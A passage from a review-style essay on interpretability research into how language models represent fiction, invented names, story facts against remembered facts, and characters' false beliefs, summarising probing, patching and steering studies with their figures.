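| Invented names | 2.1 | 4.5 | 32.7 |
| All fiction | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Only fiction that is true in its story | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Random vectors | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

The distances between the groups suggest why invented names do more damage. Dies and colleagues measured how far one group's activations would have to shift, on average, to match those of the true statements:

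| Distance from true statements | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Invented names | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Fiction | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| Random vectors | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.09 |

Statements about Norminsk look like ordinary claims about cities, and their representations lie close to those of real truths and falsehoods. This leaves little room for a boundary that counts them as true and still excludes the falsehoods. Statements about fiction lie much further away, so the probe can include them with a small adjustment. Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. On their account, Gotham City appears in many stories the model was trained on, so the model has formed a stable group for such statements, but it has no similar basis for representing statements about Norminsk.

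Spelling might explain some of the distance between fictional and true statements. The fictional vocabulary includes words from the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi, and its letter patterns differ from those of real words, while the invented names copy the patterns of real ones. But the statements about fictional cities weaken this explanation, because they are farthest from true statements even though the city names differ least from real ones in spelling.

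Group size also matters, because relabelling more statements should shift a boundary further. For cities, Dies and colleagues relabelled 1,752 invented statements but only 700 fictional ones. The comparison is fairer for medicines, with 1,000 invented statements and 804 fictional ones, and relabelling the invented ones still did about seven times as much damage.

The ordering seems more secure than the figure of 32.7%. In an expanded analysis of 21 models, real truths stopped being classified as true less than 10% of the time in almost every case. For medicines and word definitions, invented names still often caused more of these changes than fiction did. The analysis also measured familiarity by the probability the models gave to the key words, and fiction fell between factual statements and invented names.

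These results favour a third region for fiction, which is compatible with the transfer that Ying and colleagues found. Their AUROCs compare fictional statements only with one another, so they would not change if all the fictional statements shifted together away from the real ones. The most likely explanation combines the two findings, with fictional statements forming a distant group that is ordered partly along the ordinary truth direction. Testing this would require scoring real and fictional statements together with one frozen probe.

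### When strange passes for fictional

Distance from the facts need not mean that a model has marked something as a story. Much famous fiction describes things that cannot happen, and models represent that separately. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used sets of sentences that differ in only a few words:

- **probable:** chilling a drink using ice
- **improbable:** chilling a drink using snow
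- **impossible:** chilling a drink using fire
- **inconceivable:** chilling a drink using yesterday

For each pair of categories, the researchers subtracted the activations at one sentence's full stop from those at its partner's, and averaged the differences to get a direction. To sort a new pair of sentences, they checked which one lay further along that direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked as well as comparing the probabilities of the sentences, and sometimes far better. Comparing probabilities systematically failed when the nonsensical sentence used related words and the sensible one was unexpected, as with "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and "The scientific research was funded by the traveler". The directions sorted such pairs reliably.

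The directions also matched people's judgements. Lepori and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B's activations to estimate a 9% chance that a person would call cleaning a cloud possible, and 5% of people did. An estimate based on sentence probability was 57%. Across layers and over training, the models separated inconceivable events from the others first and improbable events from impossible ones last. There is some preliminary evidence that models use these directions. When Lepori and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B towards "impossible", its endings for "Someone fed the child with a" included "video game" and "new song".

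None of these sentences comes from a story, but a probe trained to tell fiction from fact could rely entirely on the property they test. If 80% of the fictional statements in a data set describe impossible events and none of the factual ones do, a probe that detects only impossibility would classify 80% of the fiction and all of the facts correctly. It would be 90% accurate on a balanced set, but it would classify "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" as fact, because the statement describes something possible.

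Crossing the two properties helps only up to a point:

| | Ordinary | Strange |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Water boils at 100°C at sea level | Wombats produce cube-shaped droppings |
| Fiction | Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street | Peter Pan can fly |

True statements can be improbable but not impossible, so none can match statements about Peter Pan in impossibility. The closest control is an impossible statement from outside any story, such as "Someone chilled a drink using fire". If a probe groups that statement with those about Peter Pan, and groups statements about Holmes with the one about boiling water, it detects impossibility rather than fiction.

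The Peter Pan pair is more useful for testing truth within fiction, because what is true in the story is physically impossible. A probe that scores "Peter Pan can fly" above "Peter Pan cannot fly" isn't following what real boys can do. The Captain America pair can't show this, since both names are equally possible. Separate scores for the two kinds of pair would show how much of the transfer between fact and fiction remains when the answer that is true in the story is physically impossible.

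## Story facts against remembered facts and what decides the answer

Suppose a prompt contains a story in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, followed by a question about where the tower is. The answer is Rome if the question is about the story and Paris if it is about the world. To get both right, a model has to store the link between the tower and Rome, recall the link to Paris that it learned in training, and select one of them. Most of the evidence on storage comes from small invented worlds, such as objects in boxes, while most of the evidence on recall and selection comes from passages that contradict something the model has learned.

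### Storing what the text describes

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) provides early evidence that language models store story facts. Li, Nye and Andreas gave two older models, BART and T5, descriptions of people draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid, and text adventures in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. They trained a linear probe to recover the state of each object after the last sentence, including changes the text only implies, such as a chest being empty once the player has taken the key.

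With T5, the probe got everything right for 75.5% of the beakers and 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects in the game. Assuming that nothing had changed since the start would have been right for 62.7% of the beakers and 74.1% of the objects and pairs. The probe recovered the complete state of the world less often, in 14.3% of the beaker texts and 53.8% of the game texts.

Li and colleagues tested whether the models use this information by patching. One text ended with the first beaker empty, and another ended with the second one empty. The researchers copied the second beaker's vectors from the second run into the first, which produced a state with both beakers empty that neither text described. T5's next instruction made sense for two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original runs.

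*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated models by their predictions instead of with probes, and concluded that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it.

A more recent experiment suggests that models don't keep a complete record as they read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used texts that describe seven boxes and their contents, then put objects in, take them out or move them, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". At that last word, CodeLlama-13B's activations contained information about what was in Box 1 but little about the other boxes. Probes could tell whether an object mentioned in the text was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is 50%), but probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%).

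The model retrieves an object's name partly by position. Some attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part, pass on where the wanted object appears in the text, and later heads use that position to fetch its name. The model handles removal more crudely, tagging a removed object in a way that suppresses its name everywhere, not only for the box it came from. Tang and colleagues used this to correctly predict errors that the models made.

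The older result is compatible with this one because BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so the activations at the words that introduce a beaker can encode its final state. A model that attends only to earlier text can't update the activations of earlier words in this way, so it probably doesn't maintain a complete representation of the story's Rome as it reads. It keeps the activations of the words it has read and works out the tower's location when asked.

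### Which facts belong together

Storing the story's fact also means linking the right words. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, read such links directly from activations. Take the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." In their account, the activation at each of these names is a sum of two parts:

activation = content of the word + binding vector

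The binding vectors of "Alice" and "Laos" match, and so do those of "Bob" and "Peru". One set of probes identifies the names, countries, foods and jobs in a text. A similarity score between binding vectors then determines which person each country, food or job is attached to.

To find the part of the activations that holds the binding vectors, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between Alice's vector and Bob's, so that the model could only guess who lived in Laos. Then they calculated which small changes to the activations would restore the right answer. For Tulu-2-13B, a model with 5,120 numbers in each vector, 50 dimensions were enough.

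The researchers built the probes from template sentences and tested them on short stories based on random facts about two people. The probes recovered all six facts in 55% of the stories, and the model's answers gave all six in 93%. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before each story, the model's answers gave all six facts in only 4% of the stories, while the probes stayed at 55%.

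A similar instruction reversed the truth direction in the opposite-day experiments described earlier. In this experiment, the model kept its record of who lives where, even though the instruction came first and could have affected how the model stored the facts. This suggests that the model stores what the text says and applies the instruction later. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models and different kinds of probe.

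None of these worlds contradicts reality. Nothing a model learns in training determines which box holds the apple or where an invented Alice lives, and Li and colleagues say they did not study background knowledge. The closest case to a conflict is Feng and colleagues' test of gender bias, in which the text gave people's genders and jobs. Both the model's answers and the probe were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, although the probe was much less biased. Feng and colleagues infer that expectations from training affect both how the model links the facts and how it answers. If so, a model might store "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" less firmly than "Alice lives in Laos".

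### What the story leaves unsaid

A story that moves the tower to Rome need not mention that the tower is made of iron or that Rome is in Italy. As with Holmes's liver, readers fill in such facts themselves. Pichler and Pagel (2026), in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do the same, using principles they drew from Lewis's account of truth in fiction. Four models judged sentences about two German short stories, Arthur Schnitzler's *Amerika* and Wolfgang Borchert's *Das Brot*. These are the best results for any model and prompt, as F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

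| Why the sentence is true or false in the story | *Amerika* | *Das Brot* |
|---|---|---|
| The story says so | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| It carries over from the world as we know it | 0.916 | 0.841 |
| It carries over from what people believed at the time | 0.905 | 0.868 |

Each score is based on only about 70 sentences, so small differences mean little, but scores for both stories drop after the first row. Ambiguous sentences are unlikely to have caused the drop for *Das Brot*, because the two researchers agreed equally often on the sentences in the first two rows. The models were usually less accurate when the prompt explained Lewis's principles than when it simply asked whether a sentence was true or false.

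Both stories take place in an ordinary world, so neither required the models to infer which other facts a change would affect. Moving the tower to Rome changes its country, and perhaps the river beside it, but not its height.

### Models that resist the premise

A model can also fail to accept the story's premise. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked four models from 2023 to write short stories in which a given statement is true, using ten conspiracy theories and ten fictional claims. The models rarely refused, although ChatGPT declined some harsher prompts based on stereotypes, but they softened the premise. Given the statement that unicorns exist, they wrote about a world where nobody believes in unicorns until someone finds one deep in the jungle. None of the stories about fictional claims treated the claim as ordinary from the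 start. In some stories by one model, the claim remained only a character's personal belief.

Khatun and Brown conclude that the models lack a stable picture of the world that they could alter. But discovery is also a common plot, and a 500-word story needs something to happen, so the pattern is weak evidence about what the models represent.

Models that know more facts may be more likely to answer from memory when a text contradicts what they learned. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, gave models false statements about which country a famous person comes from, then asked about that person. Models with better factual recall often had more trouble answering from the text. In the tower example, this would mean answering "Paris" to a question about the story.

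### A switch between the text and memory

Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied the competition between copying an answer from the text and recalling one from training. They measured how much individual attention heads raise the score of each answer and identified heads that promote one or the other. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) report in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* that intervening on these heads gave only limited control in both directions. Jin and colleagues (2024) had more success by switching off selected heads.

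Minder and colleagues looked for what decides whether a model answers from a passage in the prompt or from memory. Each of their prompts contained a passage that contradicts a known fact, an instruction and a question. For example, the model reads that the capital of France is London and has to name the capital of France, with an instruction either to ignore the passage or to use only the passage. They counted an item as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions, so a model that always follows the passage scores 0. After further training on this task, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 85% and 95%.

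To find the layers involved in Llama, the researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied the attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying them in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer between London and Paris in either direction. But when they switched it to London, London remained improbable until after layer 24. At the last token, layers 12 to 16 therefore seem to carry the choice of source, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

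Next, they tested whether a single direction holds this choice. Let t be the vector after layer 16 in the run whose answer they want to change, and s the vector from the run with the other instruction. For a direction u of length 1, the patched vector is

t′ = t − (u·t)u + (u·s)u

This replaces the part of t that lies along u with the corresponding part of s and leaves the rest of t unchanged. The researchers froze the model and adjusted u to make the patched run as likely as possible to give the other run's answer. The one-dimensional subspace is the line through activation space along the resulting u.

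In an invented example with two numbers per vector, u is (0.6, 0.8). The run with the instruction to use the passage has t = (2, 6), so u·t = 6. The run with the instruction to ignore it has s = (−6, −3), so u·s = −6. The patched vector is (2, 6) − 12 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−5.2, −3.6). Patching changes the value along u from 6 to −6 and leaves the value at right angles to u at 2.

After training, steering doesn't need a second prompt. Minder and colleagues removed the instruction and set the value along u, a single direction in one layer, to 6 to make the model answer from the passage or −6 to make it answer from memory. In the version of Llama where they had found the direction, the model answered correctly under both settings for 83% of items, compared with 95% for written instructions.

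The same direction worked in some versions of Llama that had no training on the task. Steering with it reached 73% in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, well above written instructions. Steering also beat written instructions in the base model when the prompt included ten worked examples. Without examples, the base model scored 0%, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of training in following instructions. They conclude that the switch exists before training on the task, and that the model learns to set it during that training. Gemma and Mistral have similar switches, but the researchers found a separate direction for each, so the evidence for transfer is only within model families.

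The models do better when they can copy the answer from the passage. One of the harder tests redefines a number. If the passage says that 5 = 9, then (5 + 1)/2 is 5 according to the passage and 3 in ordinary arithmetic. In another, the passage says that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, and the question is which country Tunis is in. Questions about a story often need the same kind of inference, so a model can rely on the text and still fail to work out the answer.

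### When one number is not enough

A single direction represents the passage and memory as opposites, but they often agree. If the value along the direction is the passage's contribution minus memory's, it is 0 when both contribute equally strongly and also when neither contributes.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, used two directions at right angles, one for the passage and one for the model's memory. They learned the directions by patching activations from prompts that allow only one source into prompts that allow both. The passages in their data supported what the model knew, added to it, contradicted it or were irrelevant. Along a single direction, the values for these four cases overlapped and centred near 0. With two directions, activations aligned more with the passage direction in data sets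 with many conflicts, and more with the memory direction in those where the passage mostly supported what the model knew.

To test the two directions, they steered the model without an instruction and checked how often it gave the same answer as it did with an instruction. The answers matched 83% to 96% of the time across three models, four data sets and three settings (favouring the passage, favouring memory or using both equally).

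Part of the analysis loses what the second direction adds. To follow a model through a long explanation, Islam and colleagues convert the strengths c for the passage and p for memory into shares:

passage share = c/(c + p) and memory share = p/(c + p)

The two shares always add up to 1, so each one determines the other. Strengths of 1 and 1 give the same shares as strengths of 5 and 5. The shares therefore show which source dominates at each step, but not whether the model is drawing strongly on both.

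### Three kinds of conflict

How often a model follows the text over its memory depends heavily on how the conflict arises. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) distinguishes three situations. In the first, the model sees only a passage that contradicts what it remembers. In the second, it gives its own answer before seeing the passage. In the third, the task specifies which source to use.

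The experiment used 450 questions, such as who directed a film, each paired with a one-sentence passage giving a wrong answer. A smaller test of the third regime used 100 of these items. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the passage:

| Model | Passage alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
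| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When the prompt said to rely only on the document, every model almost always did. These newer models therefore rarely resist a harmless false premise if the task is clear. For GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, changing the instruction had a far larger effect than anything else in the study.

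In the second regime, models switched to the passage's answer less often when the subject was well known. Claude switched for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the best known, and Llama for 84.6% and 53.8%. GPT-5.5 followed the passage 84.0% of the time when its earlier answer was a real turn in the conversation, but 98.2% of the time when it was only told, in a single message, what it had previously said.

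Jeripity Venkata proposes that passage quality matters most in the first regime. This would explain why one earlier study found models keeping their learned answers about 47% of the time, while another found them following the passage about 96% of the time. The first study swapped names in existing passages, which can leave them incoherent, and the second used fluent new passages. The explanation is plausible, but the new experiment didn't vary passage quality.

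All these passages are presented as fact, not as stories. A question that begins "In the story" belongs to the third regime because it specifies which source to use. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", asked after the story has ended, leaves the source open. The results for passages alone suggest that a model might well answer "Rome", but that answer is better justified after a passage presented as fact than after a story.

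### Whether the rejected answer is still there

The experiments suggest that when a model answers "Rome", Paris can be recovered only by changing the prompt or the activations and running the model again. They leave open whether Paris is present in the activations while the model is answering "Rome".

Steering gives the clearest evidence that neither the story's fact nor the learned one erases the other. In 83% of items, the model could give either answer to the same passage and question, depending on one value at layer 16. But the model seems to choose between the facts before it retrieves an answer, so it may never bring the rejected answer to the last position. The box experiment also suggests this, since the contents of the other boxes were mostly unreadable at that position.

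Telling the model to use its own knowledge is a weaker test. The last column of the table leaves out replies that gave neither answer, and the detailed figures imply that these made up about half of Gemini's replies. Gemini answered only 46.2% of the full set of questions correctly without a passage, so many of these replies may reflect facts it never knew. Recall can also fail when nothing in the passage conflicts with what the model knows. Jeripity Venkata cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues (2024) that putting a passage before the question, even an irrelevant one, led models to disregard a previously correct answer in over 60% of cases.

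A direct test would be to train a probe to read a landmark's real city at the last token when the model answers with the story's city, then test the probe on landmarks it wasn't trained on. The reverse test would be to read the story's city, "Rome", when the model answers with the real one, "Paris". That test would also have to rule out that the probe was only detecting a mention of Rome, since probes in the box experiment could easily detect whether the text had mentioned an object.

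### A choice of source is not a judgement of truth

The switch determines where an answer comes from, which is separate from whether the answer is true. A news report that is newer than the model's training shows the difference:

| Text | Learned in training | Switch set to text | Switch set to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome | The tower is in Paris | Rome (false) | Paris (true) |
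| A report names a new prime minister | The previous one is in office | The new one (true) | The previous one (false) |

A representation of truth would group the two true answers together, although they need opposite settings of the switch.

Minder and colleagues' data can't show whether their direction represents "use the text" or "give the false answer". Their passages are always false, and they trained the direction on items where the model knew the right answer, so every answer from the passage was false and every answer from memory was true. The probes in Jayabahu's game went wrong because of the same confound. Passages that correct a model's mistakes would distinguish the two possibilities. If the direction selects a source, setting it to the passage should make the model give the corrected answer.

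Jeripity Venkata's results contain a hint that truth affects whether a model answers from the passage or from memory. When told in a single message what it had previously answered, Llama followed the passage for 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. None of the other four models showed a significant gap. Llama's gap could arise without a separate representation of truth, because models tend to get well-known facts right and are also more likely to stick to them.

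The distinction also affects how to interpret mistakes outside the story. If a model outputs that the real Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the story may have changed what the model treats as true, or the model may still treat Paris as the real location and have answered from the wrong source. Setting the switch to memory and getting "Paris" wouldn't show which happened, because the learned fact remains in the model's weights either way. Finding out would require separately measuring what the model treats as true, using a probe tested on a crossed data set.

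## What probes find in false-belief stories

When a character in a story is mistaken, the story contains two versions of the same fact. Psychologists use such stories to test whether children can distinguish what someone else believes from what they themselves know. In Wimmer and Perner's 1983 version, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. The child is asked where Maxi will look for it. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), none of the three- and four-year-olds chose the blue cupboard, compared with 86% of the oldest group, aged six to nine.

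Most probing studies of the false-belief task use BigToM, a set of stories that Gandhi and colleagues built from templates in 2023. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement about what is in the pitcher has two labels, one for whether Noor believes it and one for whether it is true in the story.

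| Version | Statement | True for Noor | True for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | yes | no |

The reader's label and Noor's label agree in the first version and conflict in the second, so the stories already form a crossed data set. The reader's label is easier to work out because the swap happens in both versions, so the label depends only on whether the statement describes the pitcher before or after the swap. Noor's label also depends on whether she saw the swap. It matches the reader's label if she saw it and is the opposite if she missed it. This is the same exclusive-or as in Jayabahu's game, so a linear probe can read Noor's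 label only if the model has already combined the reader's label with whether Noor saw the swap.

### One probe for every attention head

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) started this line of work by studying two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. They gave each model a story followed by a statement, with no question or instruction, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained one logistic-regression probe on the reader's label and another on the character's label.

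In Mistral, probes could decode the reader's view from many heads, in every part of the model except the first layers. The best probe averaged 97.8% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. For the character's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy in the main analysis. Over the 100 splits, the best of these averaged 78.3%, and the top ten heads were all in layer 10.

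Zhu and colleagues checked that these ten heads scored above 75%. That happens to be the most a linear probe could score using only the reader's label and whether the character saw the event, which would let it get three of the four cases right. Such a probe would score 100% on one version of the stories and 50% on the other, whereas the best head scored 80.7% when the character saw the event and 76.2% when the character missed it. So these heads probably carry information about what the character believes, though the margin over 75% is small and they are the best heads in the model.

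### The four-class probe

Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to sort each item into one of the four rows of the table. Each probe uses a separate list of weights to score each row, then converts the four scores into probabilities. The probe on the best head was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers conclude that a single head can represent the character's and the reader's views together, including whether the two agree.

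A four-class probe can succeed even if no linear probe could read Noor's belief from the same activations. Suppose a head outputs only two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true in the story and −1 if it is false, and the second is 1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she missed it. The four combinations are the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). If each class uses the coordinates of its own corner as weights, it scores 2 there while the other classes score 0 or −2, so the probe always picks the right class. But no straight line separates the two statements that Noor believes, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from the two that she doesn't.

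The results for Mistral suggest that part of the four-class score comes from the probe doing some of the combining itself. The four-class probe does best on a head in layer 12, where it gets both labels right 79.0% of the time, so it must get the character's label right at least that often. But that head isn't among the ten best for the simple character probe, and the tenth of those scored 76.5%, so the simple probe can't have scored higher than that on the same head.

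### Steering towards the character's view

To find out whether the models use this information, Zhu and colleagues changed the outputs of the most informative heads while the model answered a question about the character's belief. They added a probe's direction to each head's output, scaled to how much that output normally varies along it. These are the shares of correct answers, and "both" is the share of stories for which the model answered correctly in both versions:

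| Direction added | Mistral: saw / missed / both | DeepSeek: saw / missed / both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 / 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.73 / 0.47 / 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 / 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.49 / 0.40 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 0.96 / 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.73 / 0.50 / 0.42 |
| Away from "this is true in the story" | 0.84 / 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.65 / 0.46 / 0.44 |
| Towards "believed but false", from the four-class probe | 0.85 / 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.74 / 0.38 |

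Without steering, Mistral mostly answered from the reader's view. Steering it towards the character's belief made almost no difference, possibly because the signal for the reader's view was too strong. Steering along the four-class direction raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 0.33 to 0.66 but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 0.95 to 0.85. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of that drop to answers in an invalid format.

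The "both" column shows whether steering made the model pay more attention to what the character saw. The right answers to the two versions are different, so a model that gets exactly one version right has usually given the same answer twice. The share of such stories is

share with exactly one right = saw + missed − 2 × both

For Mistral, the four-class direction reduced this share from 0.66 to 0.35, so the model's answers depended more on what the character had seen. For DeepSeek, the share rose from 0.46 to 0.61. Steering mainly changed which answer DeepSeek gave by default, and its score for both versions was 0.38, lower than with a random direction.

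Some of Mistral's improvement also comes from answer format. In one story, a teacher named Cheng hasn't noticed a power cut. Mistral chose the letter for "turned off" but wrote next to it that Cheng believes the projector is ready to use. This counted as a wrong answer. The steered model gave the same belief without the wrong letter, and that counted as a correction. So the baseline of 0.33 understates how often the model identified the character's belief.

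The four-class direction also had some effect on BigToM's two other tasks. One asks what the character will do next, and the other asks what the character believes, given what they did. Zhu and colleagues took the direction they had found on the first task and applied it to these:

| Model | Predicting the action: saw / missed / both | Inferring belief from action: saw / missed / both |
|---|---|---|
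| Mistral | 0.92 / 0.30 / 0.26 | 0.91 / 0.22 / 0.16 |
| Mistral, steered | 0.90 / 0.40 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.38 / 0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 / 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.50 / 0.29 |
| DeepSeek, steered | 0.75 / 0.57 / 0.37 | 0.57 / 0.57 / 0.28 |

Both models improved modestly at predicting actions. On the harder task, Mistral gained a little on the "both" score but lost 18 points on true beliefs, and DeepSeek did not improve. The same direction raised Mistral's accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0% on the false-belief questions in ToMi, an older collection of stories with a different format. It hardly changed scores on a general exam benchmark, so it isn't just making the model better or worse at answering questions in general.

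### Larger models and reworded prompts

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing on 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using the residual stream instead of single heads. Probes could generally decode the reader's view from the first layers with close to 100% accuracy, and accuracy reached 95% even in the smallest Pythia model. The character's view emerged only in the middle layers. Accuracy for it was higher in larger models, and reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Further training on instructions or human feedback raised accuracy by up to 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama but made little difference at 70 billion.

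When Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, the probes fell to chance, which shows that they were not just memorising the items. This control can't detect a shortcut that correlates with the real labels, and there may well be one for the reader's view. In many BigToM stories the event spoils something: flowers wilt, a fox steals the eggs, a cat crushes the tomatoes. The statement that the flowers have wilted is then true for the reader, and its wording alone is a clue to that. A 70-million-parameter model that scores 95% may have picked up little more than this. A classifier that sees only the words, like the one in *How High Is 0.6?*, would measure how well the wording alone predicts the labels.

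The hint doesn't help determine the character's view, because the character knows about the wilted flowers in only half of the stories. A score of 80% on the character's view may therefore be better evidence that a model has followed the story than a score of nearly 100% on the reader's view.

Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompts in four ways:

- They added ten random tokens to the statement.
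- They put a statement from another story beside the real one.
- They specified that the statement was about the end of the story.
- They stated what the character believed at the start.

The first three changes generally lowered accuracy for the character's view, while accuracy for the reader's view stayed at about 95% or higher. Specifying the time did not help, which is surprising because it should only remove an ambiguity. Stating the initial belief did help, but if Noor misses the swap, the sentence "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk" already states the answer, so the probe may do better just by matching the statement to that sentence.

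Steering easily improved a model's answers about what the character believes. Bortoletto and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong answers about the character's belief and added the result to the residual stream as the model answered. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, accuracy rose from 84% to 97% on true beliefs and from 56% to 94% on false ones, and the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose from 47% to 91%. This direction reduced both kinds of error, whereas Zhu and colleagues' direction reduced one and increased the other.

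They interpret the vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. However, it comes from comparing right answers with wrong ones, so it may partly push the model towards right answers in general. Consistent with this, steering also improved every model's results on the control stories, where the event, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee, changes nothing relevant.

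### Video models and newer language models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied Zhu and colleagues' method to models that take in video as well as text. In their GridToM data set, two figures move between three rooms on a grid, and a closed door stops one from seeing what the other does. Many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, from the middle layers to the last, separated positive from negative examples. Steering those heads raised the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly from 0.8% to 22.0%. In a second model, Qwen2-VL, steering raised it from 23.6% to 31.2%.

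This replication is weaker than it looks because of how the examples were labeled. An example counted as positive only if both its viewpoint and its conclusion about the belief were right. A probe could therefore score well by detecting wrong viewpoints, without representing what anyone believed.

Li and colleagues also gave four larger models a text-only version of GridToM. Doubao-1.5-Pro correctly answered every question about what a character believed. The other three made mistakes only on true beliefs, the opposite of Mistral's weakness. Llama-3.3-70B answered as if characters were always mistaken, so it got every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same tendency in 17 open models, where larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Pushing a model with this tendency towards "believed but false" would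 probably make it worse.

Most work from 2026 on newer language models measures the models' answers or intervenes on the models, without training probes for the two views. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that 41 open models gave to the object's old and new locations. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move, and the best was right 74.5% of the time, against 82.7% for people. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), discussed in the next section, identifies attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B that track a mismatch between a representation and the world. Outside researchers cannot probe the strongest commercial models because their weights are not public.

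### Story fact is not reality

Zhu and colleagues describe the reader's view as the model's own belief, and Bortoletto and colleagues call it a belief of "self", but the stories don't support either description. Noor's pitcher doesn't exist, so nothing the model learned in training determines which milk is in it. The reader's view is what is true in the story's frame, and Noor's belief is a second frame inside that one. Probes on these stories can separate a character's belief from the story's facts, but they can't show whether a model separates the story's facts from what it treats as actually true.

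A story about a real object would supply the missing label. Suppose that a novel puts the Eiffel Tower in either Paris or Rome, and that a character called Ana may be right or wrong about where it is. The labels for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" are then:

| The tower's place in the novel | Where Ana thinks it is | True for Ana | True in the novel | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | yes | yes | yes |
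| Paris | Rome | no | yes | yes |
| Rome | Paris | yes | no | yes |
| Rome | Rome | no | no | yes |

The statement "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" reverses every label, so the two statements together cover all eight combinations. In the third row, Ana hasn't heard that the tower has moved, so her belief is false in the novel but true in reality. A probe for the novel's facts should classify "Paris" as false there, and a probe for the model's own assessment should classify it as true. In the last row, the tower is in Paris only in the real world, which separates the model's assessment from Ana's belief.

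No published study appears to vary all three labels independently. The closest is *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), which intervenes on Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 as they complete prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The text also supplies the "reality" in these prompts, and the model has no earlier knowledge of the cup. Replacing the cup with something that has a familiar colour would add the third label. For example, Anna could believe that a polar bear is blue while the text describes it as red, and the model has learned that polar bears are white.

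## How a model answers from a character's belief instead of the facts

Probes can read a character's belief from a model's activations, and steering can change which belief the model reports. Neither explains how a model comes to answer "Elm Avenue" when the truck in the story is now on Juniper Lane. Patching, which copies activations between runs on well-chosen pairs of prompts, can help by showing what kind of information a part of the model carries.

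### A worked pair

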